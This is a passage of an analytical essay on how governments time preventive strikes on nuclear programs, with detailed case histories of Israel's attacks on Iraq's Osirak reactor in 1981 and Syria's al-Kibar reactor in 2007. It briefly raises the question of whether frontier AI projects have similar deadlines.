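# The timing of attacks on nuclear weapons programs, and whether AI projects have comparable last-chance moments

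## How nuclear weapons programs advance and when they can be attacked

A counterproliferation strike is an attack meant to stop or delay another state's acquisition of nuclear weapons. Such strikes are rare. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann wrote before the recent attacks on Iran, lists more than a dozen since 1941 against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The earliest was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Fuhrmann also includes many attacks that governments seriously considered and then decided against.

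Governments that attack nuclear programs often say that they had to act before a particular event, such as the fueling of a reactor or the completion of a bomb's worth of enriched uranium. They argue that a later attack would have been impossible, useless or followed by much worse consequences. Judging such a claim requires knowing roughly how a nuclear program advances and which parts of it outsiders can see. A government that feared a rival's frontier AI project (an effort to build AI systems at least as capable as any in existence) might come to reason in the same way.

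Almost all of these strikes are preventive, which means they are aimed at a danger the attacker expects later. A preemptive attack responds to an assault the attacker believes is about to begin. The usual textbook example is Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. A state that has no bomb cannot be about to use one, so a strike on its reactor is hard to call preemptive on nuclear grounds alone. Still, people often use the two words interchangeably. For example, the policy center that commissioned Fuhrmann's study introduced it as a history of "preemptive" strikes, although the word in his title is "preventive".

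### Two routes to the material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and can sustain a chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The US Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) that obtaining this material was the greatest single obstacle most countries would face. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use a measure called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which the possibility that a state could make a bomb can no longer be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 within highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

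Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor. Workers load uranium fuel into the core and bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which it sustains a chain reaction. From then on, neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239, and highly radioactive fission products build up. This irradiation has to continue for some time before the fuel holds a useful amount of plutonium. Operators then remove the fuel, and a separate plant extracts the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

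Criticality therefore comes early in the plutonium route. A newly started reactor holds almost no plutonium, and a state can't use that plutonium without a reprocessing plant. Small research reactors, typically under 15 megawatts of thermal power, would need more than a year to produce one significant quantity, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). The study still warns against ignoring them, since a government might want only one or two weapons, or might use a small reactor to train people for a bigger effort.

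The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can fuel a bomb. Chemical plants convert uranium concentrate into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and centrifuges spin the gas at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), that share is usually below 5 percent for power reactors, 20 percent for some research reactors, and about 90 percent for weapons. Uranium is classed as highly enriched at 20 percent and above.

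These percentages understate how much of the enrichment work has been done. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are not. Ignoring losses, reaching 20 percent means removing about 965 of the 993, and going from there to 90 percent means removing only about 27 more. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the work done by the 20 percent mark at about 90 percent of the total, which is why governments worried so much about Iran's stock of 60 percent material.

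Either route also requires weaponization, which means turning fissile material into a usable explosive device. This involves making metal parts from the material, building the rest of the device, and fitting the result to a missile or an aircraft. A state can do much of this alongside production, before it has any fissile material. The IAEA estimates that making finished metal components takes one to three weeks from pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These are cautious planning figures for inspectors, based on the assumption that every plant exists, engineers have tested every process, and the non-nuclear parts are ready.

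### What outsiders can see

Some steps in a program are milestones, meaning that they happen on a specific date. The clearest example is reactor start-up. A reactor takes years to build and satellites can photograph the site, but the chain reaction begins on a single day, though outsiders may learn of it late. A nuclear test is also a milestone. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that tests with yields of a kiloton or more would probably be detectable, and preparations for a test can be detected too. In the 1970s, Fuhrmann recounts, the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African test and asked the United States to help it attack one of South Africa's main nuclear plants, but the United States was not interested.

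But a country can stockpile a nuclear weapon without testing it, depending on the design and how much risk the country will accept, as both the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Academies point out. A government that waits for a test before acting may wait until the other side has an arsenal.

Enrichment has no comparable day. The stockpile grows gradually, and nothing physical changes when it passes the thresholds of 20 percent or 25 kilograms, which lawyers and inspectors set. The plants are also easy to hide. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help, and that finding a secret program is "enormously difficult". Enrichment and reprocessing plants release traces of chemicals, but to find a plant at an unknown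 location, inspectors would have to sample air, water and soil over areas of up to thousands of square kilometers, which a 1999 assessment found too expensive.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq spent billions of dollars on enrichment, and Western intelligence missed a large part of the effort. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites during the war, but some facilities escaped damage, partly because the planners did not know that they existed or where they were. Weaponization is even harder to track than enrichment, since much of it takes place in ordinary-looking laboratories and workshops.

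Governments' speeches are therefore biased toward steps that happen on a specific date, which are not necessarily the steps that bring a country closest to a bomb.

### Breakout time

Because enrichment has no natural date, analysts invented a measure called breakout time. This is the estimated time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, starting from its present stock and machines. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon. It also doesn't give a date, because the interval begins only if the government decides to enrich uranium for a weapon.

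The idea of breakout time became famous through the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, whose limits on centrifuges and stockpile aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade. The April 2026 edition of *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council under Obama, as writing that the one-year goal was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". Breakout time means little unless it is compared with the time outsiders need to notice a breakout and respond. If inspectors visit once a fortnight and breakout takes a week, it could be over before anyone knows it has begun.

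Breakout time is a poor measure of how close a state is to a bomb. In June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association, leaked reports of an assessment for Israel's defense minister put Iran six months from having enough fissile material and about two years from a weapon. Estimates of the time to enough material ranged from three to six months that summer, because analysts disagreed about how well Iran's newer centrifuges worked and how fast its engineers could rearrange them. The usual calculation covers only declared plants, although the US government long considered a secret plant the more likely path to a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service. The calculation also covers the material for only one bomb. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, proposed looking at "effective breakout" as well, because a state with enough gas for one bomb still has much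 left to do.

None of this measures intent. Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, but the US State Department still saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association worries that focusing on breakout makes people think a state must be stopped before it has one significant quantity, and that this belief can then be used to justify bombing. The worry is fair, but the association also concedes that the work after enrichment is easier to hide and harder to quantify, so someone who can count centrifuges but can't see workshops has a real reason to treat the last countable step as the last safe one. The strength of that reason depends on the quality of the intelligence on weaponization, which varies from case to case.

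### Latency and the threshold

Nuclear latency is a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons, whether or not it intends to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats it as a spectrum. A country with a uranium mine and a small research reactor is near the bottom, while one with large enrichment or reprocessing plants, the relevant explosives expertise and suitable missiles is near the top. A threshold state is near the top and can build a bomb quickly once it decides to, though there is no agreed definition of where the threshold lies. Some countries reach the threshold through an ordinary nuclear industry. Others want the option of a bomb and deliberately stop short of building one, a strategy called hedging, or "latency with intent" in Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran's phrase.

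Scholars disagree about whether latency protects a country or endangers it. Fuhrmann's later book chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, opens with a warning from the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč, who said in March 1977 that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The chapter describes three ways a latent state might deter an attacker: threatening to build a bomb, threatening to build one and use it later, or leaving the enemy unsure whether the state already has one. Fuhrmann thinks latency can bring security, though with many obstacles. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark find that it mostly brings risk. Kenneth Waltz, who was otherwise relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons, called unbuilt arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent". Tristan Volpe argues that as a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more believable, but its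 promise not to becomes less believable.

As a state gets closer to building a nuclear weapon, its enemies can have more reason to attack before it has a weapon to retaliate with. Scholars call this period the window of vulnerability.

An attack on a nuclear weapons program becomes much more dangerous once the first bomb is ready, but it remains possible. Waltz thought attacks on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine", but Fuhrmann gives counterexamples: the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991. The distinction between more dangerous and impossible matters whenever a leader says that it will soon be too late to attack.

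The feasibility of an attack depends on more than the target's progress. Fuhrmann stresses the number of sites. A program that depends on a single facility is a tempting target for one raid, while a program with half a dozen important plants would require a campaign that is less likely to succeed. Even a single facility may need to be attacked more than once. After a raid on the Norwegian heavy water plant failed in 1942, the Allies bombed it, and Germany lost a few months of production. In 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the plant's heavy water away. Political consequences also matter. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation.

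### Trigger, deadline and opportunity

An attack's timing can depend on a trigger, a deadline and an opportunity, so it is better to look for all three than for a single event. The trigger is the event that leads a government to decide to attack. The deadline is an event after which the attacker expects an attack to be impossible, useless, or much more difficult or harmful. The opportunity is a temporary condition outside the program that makes an attack easier, such as weakened air defenses.

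A hypothetical case shows how the trigger, deadline and opportunity for an attack can fall at different times. Norland is secretly building a reactor, and its neighbor Sudland has fought two wars with it. The trigger comes in January, when a defector brings Sudland photographs of the reactor hall and the cabinet decides to destroy it. The deadline is December, when Norland's engineers plan to start the reactor, because Sudland's leaders are unwilling to bomb a running reactor and spread radioactive material over the border. The opportunity comes in June, when Norland sends half of its air-defense batteries to put down a rebellion on its far frontier. The batteries are due back in August, and Sudland's aircraft attack in July.

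That evening Sudland's prime minister announces that the reactor was about to start operating. This is true, and it explains why the attack could not wait until the following year, but not why it happened in July. Without the rebellion, the aircraft would probably have flown in the autumn, against full defenses. If there had been no start-up date, the cabinet might have tried sanctions first, and it would not have made a decision at all without the photographs.

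Real cases are messier. A single event can fill two roles, as when a government learns that fuel has arrived and is both shocked into deciding and made aware of how long it has left. The deadline also depends on what the attacker expects, which can be wrong. Norland's reactor, for example, might have been two years behind schedule. And a milestone is not automatically a deadline. If Sudland had cared nothing about fallout, it would have had no reason to treat December as one.

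Each case from Osirak to Iran has to be examined for the event that led to the decision, the loss the government expected from waiting, and any temporary condition that made that month better for an attack than the next. Officials will probably mention the deadline most readily, since it makes an attack sound forced. Evidence of an opportunity is more likely to appear in military records and memoirs than in the speech on the night of the raid.

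## Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, 1981

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16 fighters bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor about 12 miles southeast of Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. The next day Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said that the reactor would soon have been running, and that no Israeli government could have bombed it after that. The earliest start-up date it gave was the beginning of July, about a day after Israel's general election on 30 June. Begin's opponents asked which of the two dates was the real reason for the attack's timing, which is hard to tell from the calendar because the dates were so close.

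### Five years of trying to stop the reactor

In late 1974 Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite power reactor, the type France had used to make plutonium for its own bombs. France refused and offered a large research reactor instead, according to the former Israeli intelligence analyst Rafael Ofek in Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*. The two governments signed a framework agreement in 1975 and a contract in 1976. The reactor was designed to run at 40 megawatts, but its operators could raise that to 70.

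The fuel worried Israel as much as the reactor did. France had promised Iraq 72 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which could be used directly in a bomb. That was enough for three or four bombs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *That Israeli raid on the Iraqi reactor*. France later proposed a substitute called "caramel", enriched to only 7.5 percent, but Iraq rejected it. Italy was also supplying a "hot lab" in which Iraq could have reprocessed spent fuel to extract plutonium, the other material used in bombs.

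Israeli diplomats pressed France and the United States for five years to stop the project, without success, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid* (2021). In April 1979, intruders blew up the reactor's core at a plant near Toulon, days before it was due to leave for Iraq. The French suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Time's *Attack*, written soon after the 1981 airstrike, put the resulting delay at two years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) puts it at six months. In June 1980, an unknown killer beat to death Yahia El-Meshad, the Egyptian-born head of Iraq's nuclear program, in a Paris hotel. That August, French employees in Iraq received death threats by letter.

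The first 12 kilograms of French fuel also reached Iraq in June 1980. On 17 July Begin told the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, that he wanted President Carter to do everything possible to stop further uranium shipments before it was "too late". Lewis (1981), in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a cable he sent to Washington two days after the attack, recalled that he had left the meeting expecting Israel to act alone, perhaps within six months and well before Iraq had a weapon. When Lewis brought a reassuring American reply in August, Begin answered that Israel did not intend "to rely on promises".

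### Iran's raid of 30 September 1980

War broke out between Iraq and Iran that September. On the 29th, Lewis's embassy reported hints that Israel might use the fighting as cover for an air strike on the reactor. Two Iranian F-4 jets attacked the site the next day but did little damage. A CIA report cited by USC Dornsife judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings".

The raid still delayed the reactor by months, because it frightened away the French and Italian technicians. Lewis became convinced that Israel had planned its own strike, then shelved the plan when the Iranians attacked first, until the technicians' return made it possible again that the reactor would start up. This was his inference; Begin told him only, on 5 October, that the attackers had not been Israeli.

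While the technicians were away, nobody from France could check on the enriched uranium at the site, and Iraq suspended international inspections, saying the war made them too dangerous. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, but Israeli officials could still cite the episode as an argument against relying on inspectors. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's raid*, the Iraqi newspaper *Al-Thawra* assured Iranians on 4 October that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy" and not against them. Begin read the passage aloud after the attack, and his government's announcement attributed the same thought to Saddam Hussein.

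### The dates that Israel set and dropped

Israel had begun tentative planning in 1978. Early in 1980, Ezer Weizman, the defense minister, chose an air attack but then suspended the plan. He resigned that May after serious disagreements with Begin, who took over the defense ministry and ordered the air force to resume its preparations. The plan was approved in October 1980. According to Time, the discussions had been prompted partly by an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small weapons within a year.

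Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and two other ministers opposed the raid because they feared for Israel's relations with the United States. The heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence were also against it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former colleagues of PM mark Osirak anniversary* (2011). Israeli planners expected a successful attack to delay Iraq by several months, or by several years at most. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, doubted that this delay justified the danger to the pilots and the reaction abroad. So even the planners saw what Begin later called the "last opportunity" as a chance to gain time.

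The government then set five dates for the attack, by Time's count. It dropped the first, in November 1980, because the French had evacuated most of their staff and work on the reactor seemed to have stopped indefinitely. It dropped a plan to attack in February because Yadin objected again. Israel never disclosed why it abandoned a date in March.

Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party, stopped the next attempt. He had learned that the attack would take place on 10 May, the day of the deciding round of France's presidential election, and he sent Begin a handwritten letter urging him not to go ahead. (*Air & Space Forces Magazine* gives the planned date as 17 May, but the accounts from 1981 agree on the 10th.) Peres expected François Mitterrand to win and believed that he would make the reactor militarily harmless. He warned that the raid would leave Israel as isolated "as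 a lonely shrub in the desert". After the attack, Begin released the letter as proof that his rival had opposed the operation in principle, while Peres insisted that he had objected only to the date. The letter partly supports both men, because the election was a reason to avoid that particular date, but the warning about isolation applied to an attack on any day.

The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon’s fears* (2021) reports, from declassified army papers, that the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, had chosen 31 May for the attack. He then told the air force commander to delay it by a week because Begin was to meet President Anwar Sadat of Egypt on 4 June.

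By then the secret was getting out. On 22 May an opposition member of parliament, Moshe Shahal, learned of the plan from Weizman, who thought it "adventurist". Further delay would have given the news more time to spread, and the attack depended on surprise. When the F-16s arrived, the Iraqi gunners were eating supper with their radars switched off. Begin was careful even with his cabinet. According to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981), most of his ministers first heard of the raid when he called them to his house while the aircraft were in the air.

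### The official case

The bombing took 80 seconds, and 14 of the 16 bombs hit. The Government of Israel justified the attack in an announcement, which it passed on to the UN Security Council in its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. It said that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target. Citing "most reliable sources", it said the reactor might go into operation at the beginning of July or the beginning of September. It argued that the reactor would then be "hot" and that bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of people, so Israel would have had to watch passively while Iraq made its bombs.

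A later section covers the physics of whether bombing a running reactor would really have irradiated Baghdad. The question matters for the timing of the decision because Begin's advisers believed it would, or at least expected others to believe so. Ofek recalls that the most critical information Israel's leaders asked for was the date the reactor would become hot. They worried about the morality of irradiating civilians and the political damage it would do to Israel.

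By Begin's reasoning, the July deadline mattered because Israel would then lose its ability to attack, long before Iraq could retaliate. The deadline had little to do with how close Iraq was to a bomb, because starting a reactor is an early step toward a plutonium bomb. Estimates of the time Iraq needed for a weapon ranged from one year, according to Israeli intelligence, to ten, according to the head of the IAEA.

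At a press conference on 9 June, Begin said Israel had faced a "terrible dilemma": it could act then, or stay passive and lose the last opportunity to destroy the reactor without those casualties. He spoke of preventing another Holocaust. The announcement had already promised that Israel would not "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people", and a few days later Begin told American television viewers that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel", as All Israel News reports. This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. The fueling argument was a reason not to wait past the summer of 1981, but the doctrine had no deadline and committed later governments to act against any enemy's program, whatever stage it had reached.

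Begin's word alone is weak evidence for the July date, because some of the official statements about the raid were wrong. The government said that it had chosen a Sunday because the foreign experts would be resting, and that none of them had been hurt. But the raid killed a French technician, and an Israeli intelligence officer had worked out from the times of intercepted telephone calls that the site was nearly idle on Fridays and Saturdays and partly active on Sundays. Begin also described a secret weapons laboratory 130 feet under the reactor, then corrected the depth to 13 feet. The head of France's atomic energy commission called the story a fabrication.

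### When the reactor would have started

Several estimates of the start-up date have survived, most of them Israeli.

| When given | Whose estimate | Expected start-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1980 | Israeli military intelligence | Between July and November 1981 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Before the raid | Military intelligence's technical section | By July 1981 | Israel Defense |
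| About late May 1981 | Two reports to Begin's office | As early as the first week of July | Time |
| 8 June 1981 | Israeli government | Beginning of July or beginning of September | Government of Israel |
| June 1981 | Begin, speaking to the public | In one to three months | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 16 June 1981 | Saguy | Iraq's national day | The Christian Science Monitor |
| June 1981 | French technicians at the site | End of 1981 | The Christian Science Monitor |

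The Israeli figures conflict less than they seem to. Begin's "one to three months" is the time from the attack to the government's two dates, 1 July (24 days later) and 1 September (86 days later). The claim that the reactor was less than a month from starting is true only of the earlier date. Both dates fall within the window that military intelligence had estimated the previous autumn. The end of that window had since moved up from November to September, as one would expect with better information.

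The newspaper printed Saguy's date as 17 June, almost certainly a slip for 17 July, the anniversary of the coup that brought Iraq's ruling party to power. The Iraqis had named the reactor Tammuz after that anniversary, so they might well have wanted to inaugurate it on that day. If this was the plan, Israel still had nearly six weeks left when it attacked on 7 June.

The early end of the range, July, is suspect because it did not change between autumn 1980 and June 1981, although work at the site had stopped for several months in between. If the autumn estimate was made before the technicians left, their absence should have pushed the date back, but none of the accounts explains why it didn't.

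The French technicians' estimate is outside the Israeli range. The technicians were installing the reactor and knew the schedule, but once Israel had bombed it, France had an interest in making the danger look remote. Their estimate may also have been for the start of regular operation, which can come well after the first chain reaction.

Lewis, who had no reason to favor Begin's account, wrote in his cable that he understood American officials to share Israel's assessment that the reactor was essentially ready to operate once the additional fuel elements had been shipped and installed. Israel claimed that a second consignment of 12 kilograms had left France just before the attack, and Ofek gives about 13 kilograms as the fuel for one core. If both are right, little work remained and the reactor could have started operating in July, although Israel's own intelligence supported September equally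 well.

The reactor therefore could not start up until France delivered the fuel, and France had just elected François Mitterrand, who Peres believed would restrain the project. Israel attacked four weeks after the election. Both Labor and the American government complained that Israel had given Mitterrand no time. According to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, he concluded that the existing contract bound him, so waiting might have gained nothing. Still, if France had withheld the fuel, as Begin had asked Carter to help arrange a year earlier, the deadline would have been postponed without an attack.

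### The election of 30 June

Labor accused the government of timing the attack for political gain. According to JTA's *Israel raid becomes tangled in election campaign politics*, Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff and Labor's spokesman on the issue, had information that the reactor was further from completion than Begin suggested. Gur argued that the air force could have attacked after the election, because Begin and his cabinet would remain in office for several months even if they lost.

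Gur's argument holds if the reactor was due to start in September, or even on 17 July, but not if it was due to start on 1 July, because an attack "after the election" would then have come no earlier than the start date. Begin could not know which date was right. A cautious planner who believed that bombing a running reactor would spread fallout would have assumed the earliest one.

The events of the preceding months also cast some doubt on the suspicion that Begin ordered the raid to win votes. Lewis had predicted an Israeli attack in July 1980, and the first planned date was in November 1980, before the six-month election campaign had begun. Begin's Likud party would have benefited most from a raid in January, when it trailed Labor in the polls by 14 percent to 44, yet Israel let the February date pass because a minister objected. A poll shortly before the attack had Likud ahead by 38 to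 33. Israel also doesn't seem to have planned at first to publicize the raid. On the morning of 8 June, the deputy defense minister told an American diplomat that Israel would wait to be asked about it and then play it down, according to the U.S. State Department's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981). Israel announced the raid only after Amman Radio had reported an attack. This is only modest evidence, though, because nobody could have expected the destruction of a reactor to stay secret for the three weeks until the election, and Begin used the story enthusiastically once it was out.

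A different electoral motive fits the record better. Begin may have feared that he would lose and that Peres would never order the attack. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports that he reasoned this way, although it also reports that Peres was leading in the polls, which contradicts the poll taken just before the raid. Begin would have had more reason to fear this in the winter, when he was far behind. If he still feared it in June, the election was a second deadline alongside the reactor's, because he expected that after it Israel might not have a prime minister willing to order the attack.

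Lewis weighed all this in a cable two days after the raid. He thought the choice of that particular weekend could well have reflected other considerations, above all a wish to warn Syria to remove its missiles from Lebanon, and that electoral considerations were "not totally absent". But he found Begin's argument about a very narrow window credible if one accepted its premise, that an Iraqi nuclear weapons capability within one, two or three years was an unacceptable risk to Israel. The cable is imperfect evidence, because Lewis was guessing at what Begin's cabinet had discussed and, having warned Washington repeatedly, was also showing that he had been right. But he had heard Begin state the same premise at their first meeting on the subject, in July 1980, and he wrote that he was not "trying to defend" the timing, which had badly damaged American diplomacy.

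On this evidence, the reactor explains why Israel attacked at all in the first half of 1981. The election at most made Begin less willing to accept another postponement.

### Why 7 June

Israel was first prompted to attack in the summer and autumn of 1980, when French fuel began to arrive and intelligence reports warned of an Iraqi weapon within a year. Begin appealed to Carter in July and had approval for an attack by October. The technicians' return in early 1981 revived the plan, but the date of their return is uncertain. Time places it before the February attack date, while a popular history by Cooch has foreign workers returning by the end of March. If Cooch is right, Israel set the February date while the site was still idle, and the plan's timing depended less on the reactor's progress than Lewis believed. The final prompt was probably two reports about the first week of July, which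 reached Begin's office around the time of the leak. He gave the order on 5 June.

The deadline was start-up, as Israel expected it and as Israel understood the danger of fallout.

The opportunity is harder to identify. The F-16s were essential to the plan as flown, and Israel had them early only because Iran's revolution led to the cancellation of an Iranian order. They started arriving in July 1980, and the sabotage at Toulon had helped to keep the reactor unfinished until they were ready. But Israel would still have the planes after July 1981, and Iraq would still be at war with Iran. American inattention may have been more temporary. Lewis's talks with Begin lapsed after December 1980, when the Reagan administration was about to take over, and the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* suggests that Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent. None of these conditions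 limited the opportunity to a particular week.

Scheduling explains why Israel attacked on 7 June. Israel wanted a Sunday, and when Begin gave the order, four were left before 1 July: 7, 14, 21 and 28 June. His meeting with Sadat had ruled out 31 May, and he chose the first Sunday after the meeting. The secret was already leaking, and the earliest date anyone expected the reactor to start was still three weeks away.

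## Israel's attack on the al-Kibar reactor in Syria, 2007

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, called al-Kibar after the nearest town. Begin had announced the Osirak raid within a day, but Prime Minister Ehud Olmert said nothing in public, and Israel did not confirm the attack until March 2018. The evidence about its timing therefore comes mainly from a briefing that American officials gave in April 2008 and from accounts that participants gave years later.

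Israel spent more than five years trying to stop Osirak before bombing it. It had proof of al-Kibar for only six months before the attack, because it got that proof when Syria had already been building the reactor for about six years. The discovery came so close to the deadline for attacking that either one could seem to explain the date of the strike by itself.

### Three years of suspicion

In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up a secret nuclear program, which surprised Israeli intelligence. According to *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019), Mossad analysts reported two months later that Syria had a program too, but the agency's director, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. That spring the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between North Korea and a spot in the Syrian desert, and told Israel.

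American intelligence was just as unsure. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials said they had seen signs of contact between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians since 2001. By 2005 they knew roughly which region to search. Satellite images then showed a large building whose exterior was already complete. No cooling system, heavy ventilation or large power supply was visible. The Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide the building's resemblance to North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon.

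In 2006 Israeli military intelligence asked the Mossad to confirm or refute its suspicions. Several operations abroad found nothing. Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, recalled that many colleagues thought the search was a waste of resources (Shoval and Limor, 2018, *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site*).

In the first days of March 2007, Israel obtained proof that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor. Mossad agents entered the house in Vienna where Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was staying during an IAEA meeting, and copied files from his computer. (Some accounts put the break-in in London.) *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that the files included about three dozen color photographs from inside the building, some of them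 showing North Korean workers.

Dagan showed the findings to Olmert on 8 March, and Olmert decided to destroy the reactor as soon as possible. He needed little justification beyond the Begin Doctrine. In early April the Turkish prime minister told him that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was willing to open secret peace talks, which Olmert had asked about in February. The offer did not change his mind about the reactor.

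### Bush's refusal

Olmert wanted the United States to do the bombing, partly as a warning to Iran. On 18 April the Israeli defense minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, about the discovery, and Dagan then took the photographs to Washington. President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to those in satellite images of the building. A CIA team set up to challenge the finding concluded that the building was either a reactor or a fake one.

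By June, nobody in the small group seriously doubted that Syria was building a reactor, but they disagreed about its purpose. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters for a decade. He had medium confidence that North Korea had helped build the reactor. He also believed that it was part of a weapons program, but with "low confidence", because the agencies could not find the other parts of such a program.

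Those two words badly weakened Olmert's request. Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, and he wrote in his memoir that he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice opposed a strike, and only Vice President Dick Cheney argued for one.

Bush telephoned Olmert on 13 July, by Makovsky's dating, to say he preferred diplomacy. He planned to send Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under supervision by the Security Council's five permanent members. Olmert replied that Assad would use the talks to stall until the reactor was "hot", a fear several of Bush's advisers shared. Ariel Levite, an Israeli nonproliferation expert, used the phrase "too early, too early—oops—too late" to sum up American policy toward earlier nuclear programs.

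Olmert said that Israel would act alone. Bush answered, "We will not get in your way," according to Doran's *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Israeli journalist Yaakov Katz's book on the operation.

### How the reactor's progress became a date

After Israeli intelligence identified the building, it had to work out how soon the reactor would start running. Yadlin called this "a race against time". According to Shoval and Limor, the question dominated dozens of meetings among intelligence officers, the military and the Israel Atomic Energy Commission. The participants ruled out bombing an active reactor because they expected it to cause mass deaths and decades of pollution, for which the world would hold Israel responsible. The site was 900 yards from the Euphrates, which flows into Iraq. They concluded that the speed of construction would decide when Israel attacked.

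This rule worked only while there was construction to watch. In early August 2007 the Syrians finished the outside of the pump house and the pipeline that would bring cooling water from the river. The American officials said in 2008 that nothing visible remained to be built after that. They assessed that operation "could have begun at any time", although weeks to months of testing were likely.

The first half of that sentence is about warning, and the second is about what the Syrians would probably do. An official at the briefing said the agencies had already seen everything they could expect to see from outside, so they had to assume that Syria might "throw the switch at any time". A government that had made its attack depend on visible progress therefore had no further signs to wait for.

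Israel attacked about a month later, before the Syrians had put any fuel in the reactor. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, confirmed in September 2026 that loading the fuel was the only step left (The Brussels Times, *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons*, 2026). If the American estimate of the testing was right, Syria could have started the reactor in autumn 2007. On 6 September, Israel therefore probably had some weeks left, and possibly a few months, but it had no reliable way to tell which.

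Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, did not accept that the reactor's start-up was a firm deadline. The timetable assumed that an attack after start-up would contaminate the Euphrates. Barak argued in the security cabinet (the ministers who must approve operations likely to lead to war) that a careful attack soon after start-up would not. Olmert gave a long rebuttal, and the cabinet sided with him. A later section examines the physics of contamination.

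Barak wanted the time so that the army's northern command could prepare for Syrian retaliation. Olmert suspected that Barak hoped to see him forced out and then to lead the attack himself. The Winograd Commission, an official inquiry into Olmert's handling of the 2006 war in Lebanon, was due to publish its final report around the end of the year. Its interim report in April had already driven his approval rating down to 3 percent.

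Barak told Katz that Olmert was set on attacking and showed little interest in the details. Neither Barak nor Olmert is a neutral witness, but Barak's stated reason has some independent support. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, also recalled that the army was not ready for war that summer. The army spent those months buying equipment and training under the pretext of correcting faults exposed in Lebanon. Israel therefore had reasons both not to attack in July and not to wait until winter.

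### The fear of a leak

Surprise mattered even more at al-Kibar than at Osirak. The Syrians had relied on concealment and had put no air-defense missiles near the building. If Assad learned that Israel knew about it, he could bring in missiles or fill the building with civilians. Hayden worried that Assad would turn it into a day-care center.

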